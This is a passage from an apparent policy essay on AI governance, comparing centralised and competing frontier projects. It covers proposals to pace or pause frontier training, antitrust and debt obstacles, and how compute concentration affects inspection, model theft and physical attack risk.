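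Davidson and Hadshar's middle course is to keep several projects but require a central body's approval before any of them trains a much more capable model. A body that can only refuse approval has far less power than a project that trains the model and keeps it, though the critic would call this a form of centralisation too. Some AI companies began asking for something close to this kind of approval in 2026.

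### Which builders could slow down?

In November 2026, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Altman and Elon Musk had backed his earlier call for a slowdown, but David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had rejected a bailout a year earlier, called the new plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported.

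OpenAI's leaders made a different proposal at the end of that month, according to The Next Web. Altman and Brockman want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggest perplexity as the measure, which is how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that developers could easily game this measure. Kaplan also thought it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error.

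The proposals carry different legal risks. Competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking American antitrust law. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to such an agreement, the Associated Press reported. Companies that lobby together for a law face much less legal risk, because American courts generally protect lobbying and obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. OpenAI's plan would therefore need legal protection from the government more than Amodei's would. Amodei had asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver, but most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November preferred guidance from regulators to a formal exemption.

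A single public project would avoid the antitrust problem because it would have no competitors to coordinate with. One person could order it to stop, but could also order it to continue. Competing developers would need an agreement or a law to stop together, but there are only about five of them, and nearly all of their compute belongs to them or to a few American cloud companies. A law covering both groups would reach most of the important AI compute in the West, but not China's.

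Debt and leases push builders to keep their chips earning, but not necessarily to keep training models on them. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers. About two-thirds of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, so stopping all of that work for 90 days would free capacity costing about $6.6 billion. Anthropic would still owe the money, including its rent to SpaceX, which takes 90 days' notice to end. But the freed chips could serve customers, and a company that had been short of compute might sell most of the capacity.

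Repaying debt would be much harder if every developer paused development for a year. Shifting all research chips to serving customers would double OpenAI's capacity for that work and roughly triple Anthropic's. Chip rents would probably fall, and the first companies in trouble would be those that had borrowed against chips whose rental contracts end before the loans do. Their lenders would have good reason to lobby against the pause. A developer that paused alone could lose customers to a better model within days, and its payment commitments are based on rapid growth. So debt is a modest obstacle to the short wait that Amodei proposes but a serious one to a long pause, whether a company pauses alone or with others.

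Hyperscalers are better placed than independent developers to bear a pause in training, since a company like Google can move idle chips to search or advertising. A government has no lenders to satisfy, but it may find a pause hard to justify if it has told voters that it is in a race. Under any of these arrangements, a pause in training doesn't stop construction. A developer that quadruples its compute every year would have about 40 percent more after a 90-day pause.

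### Are a few large sites easier to inspect and guard?

Any rule about training would be easier to check at developers that keep most of their compute at a few sites. At the end of 2025, SpaceX's two Memphis sites held about nine-tenths of the compute its AI division used. Two Amazon campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, held up to 56 percent of Anthropic's, if the Mississippi site was entirely for Anthropic, as one industry analyst believes. The Abilene campus had about 510,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026, less than a third of what OpenAI had been using three months earlier. DeepMind would be the hardest to inspect, because it shares Google's machines with search and with outside customers.

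Large campuses are also hard to hide. Satellite images show them, as they did at Horinger, and a site that draws hundreds of megawatts needs a utility or gas supplier that knows about it. Outsiders can therefore estimate roughly how many chips a site has, but they can tell very little about what the chips are doing.

To enforce a pause, inspectors would have to tell training apart from serving customers. Pre-training should be visible in the traffic between chips, because it ties thousands of them together for weeks. Reinforcement learning is harder to spot, because much of it consists of running the model, as a chatbot does when it answers a user. Kaplan's objection to perplexity also matters here, because a limit that pushed developers towards reinforcement learning would push them towards the kind of training that is hardest to detect.

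Guarding a few sites works best before a model has outside users. During training, its owner can keep it in one or two buildings with few staff. Once it has customers, its owner copies it to every datacenter that serves them, and a thief needs to steal only one of these copies. Anthropic, for example, sells its models through three other companies' clouds. A government project could avoid the risk of theft from these datacenters by keeping its models to itself, but the public would then lose the access that Davidson and Hadshar consider the best protection against concentrated power.

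Concentrating the machines also makes each site a better target for physical attack. Iran's threat against Stargate UAE named a single campus. Destroying one of five similar sites would remove a fifth of a project's computing power, while destroying its only site would stop its training until somebody built another, which takes about two years in the United States.
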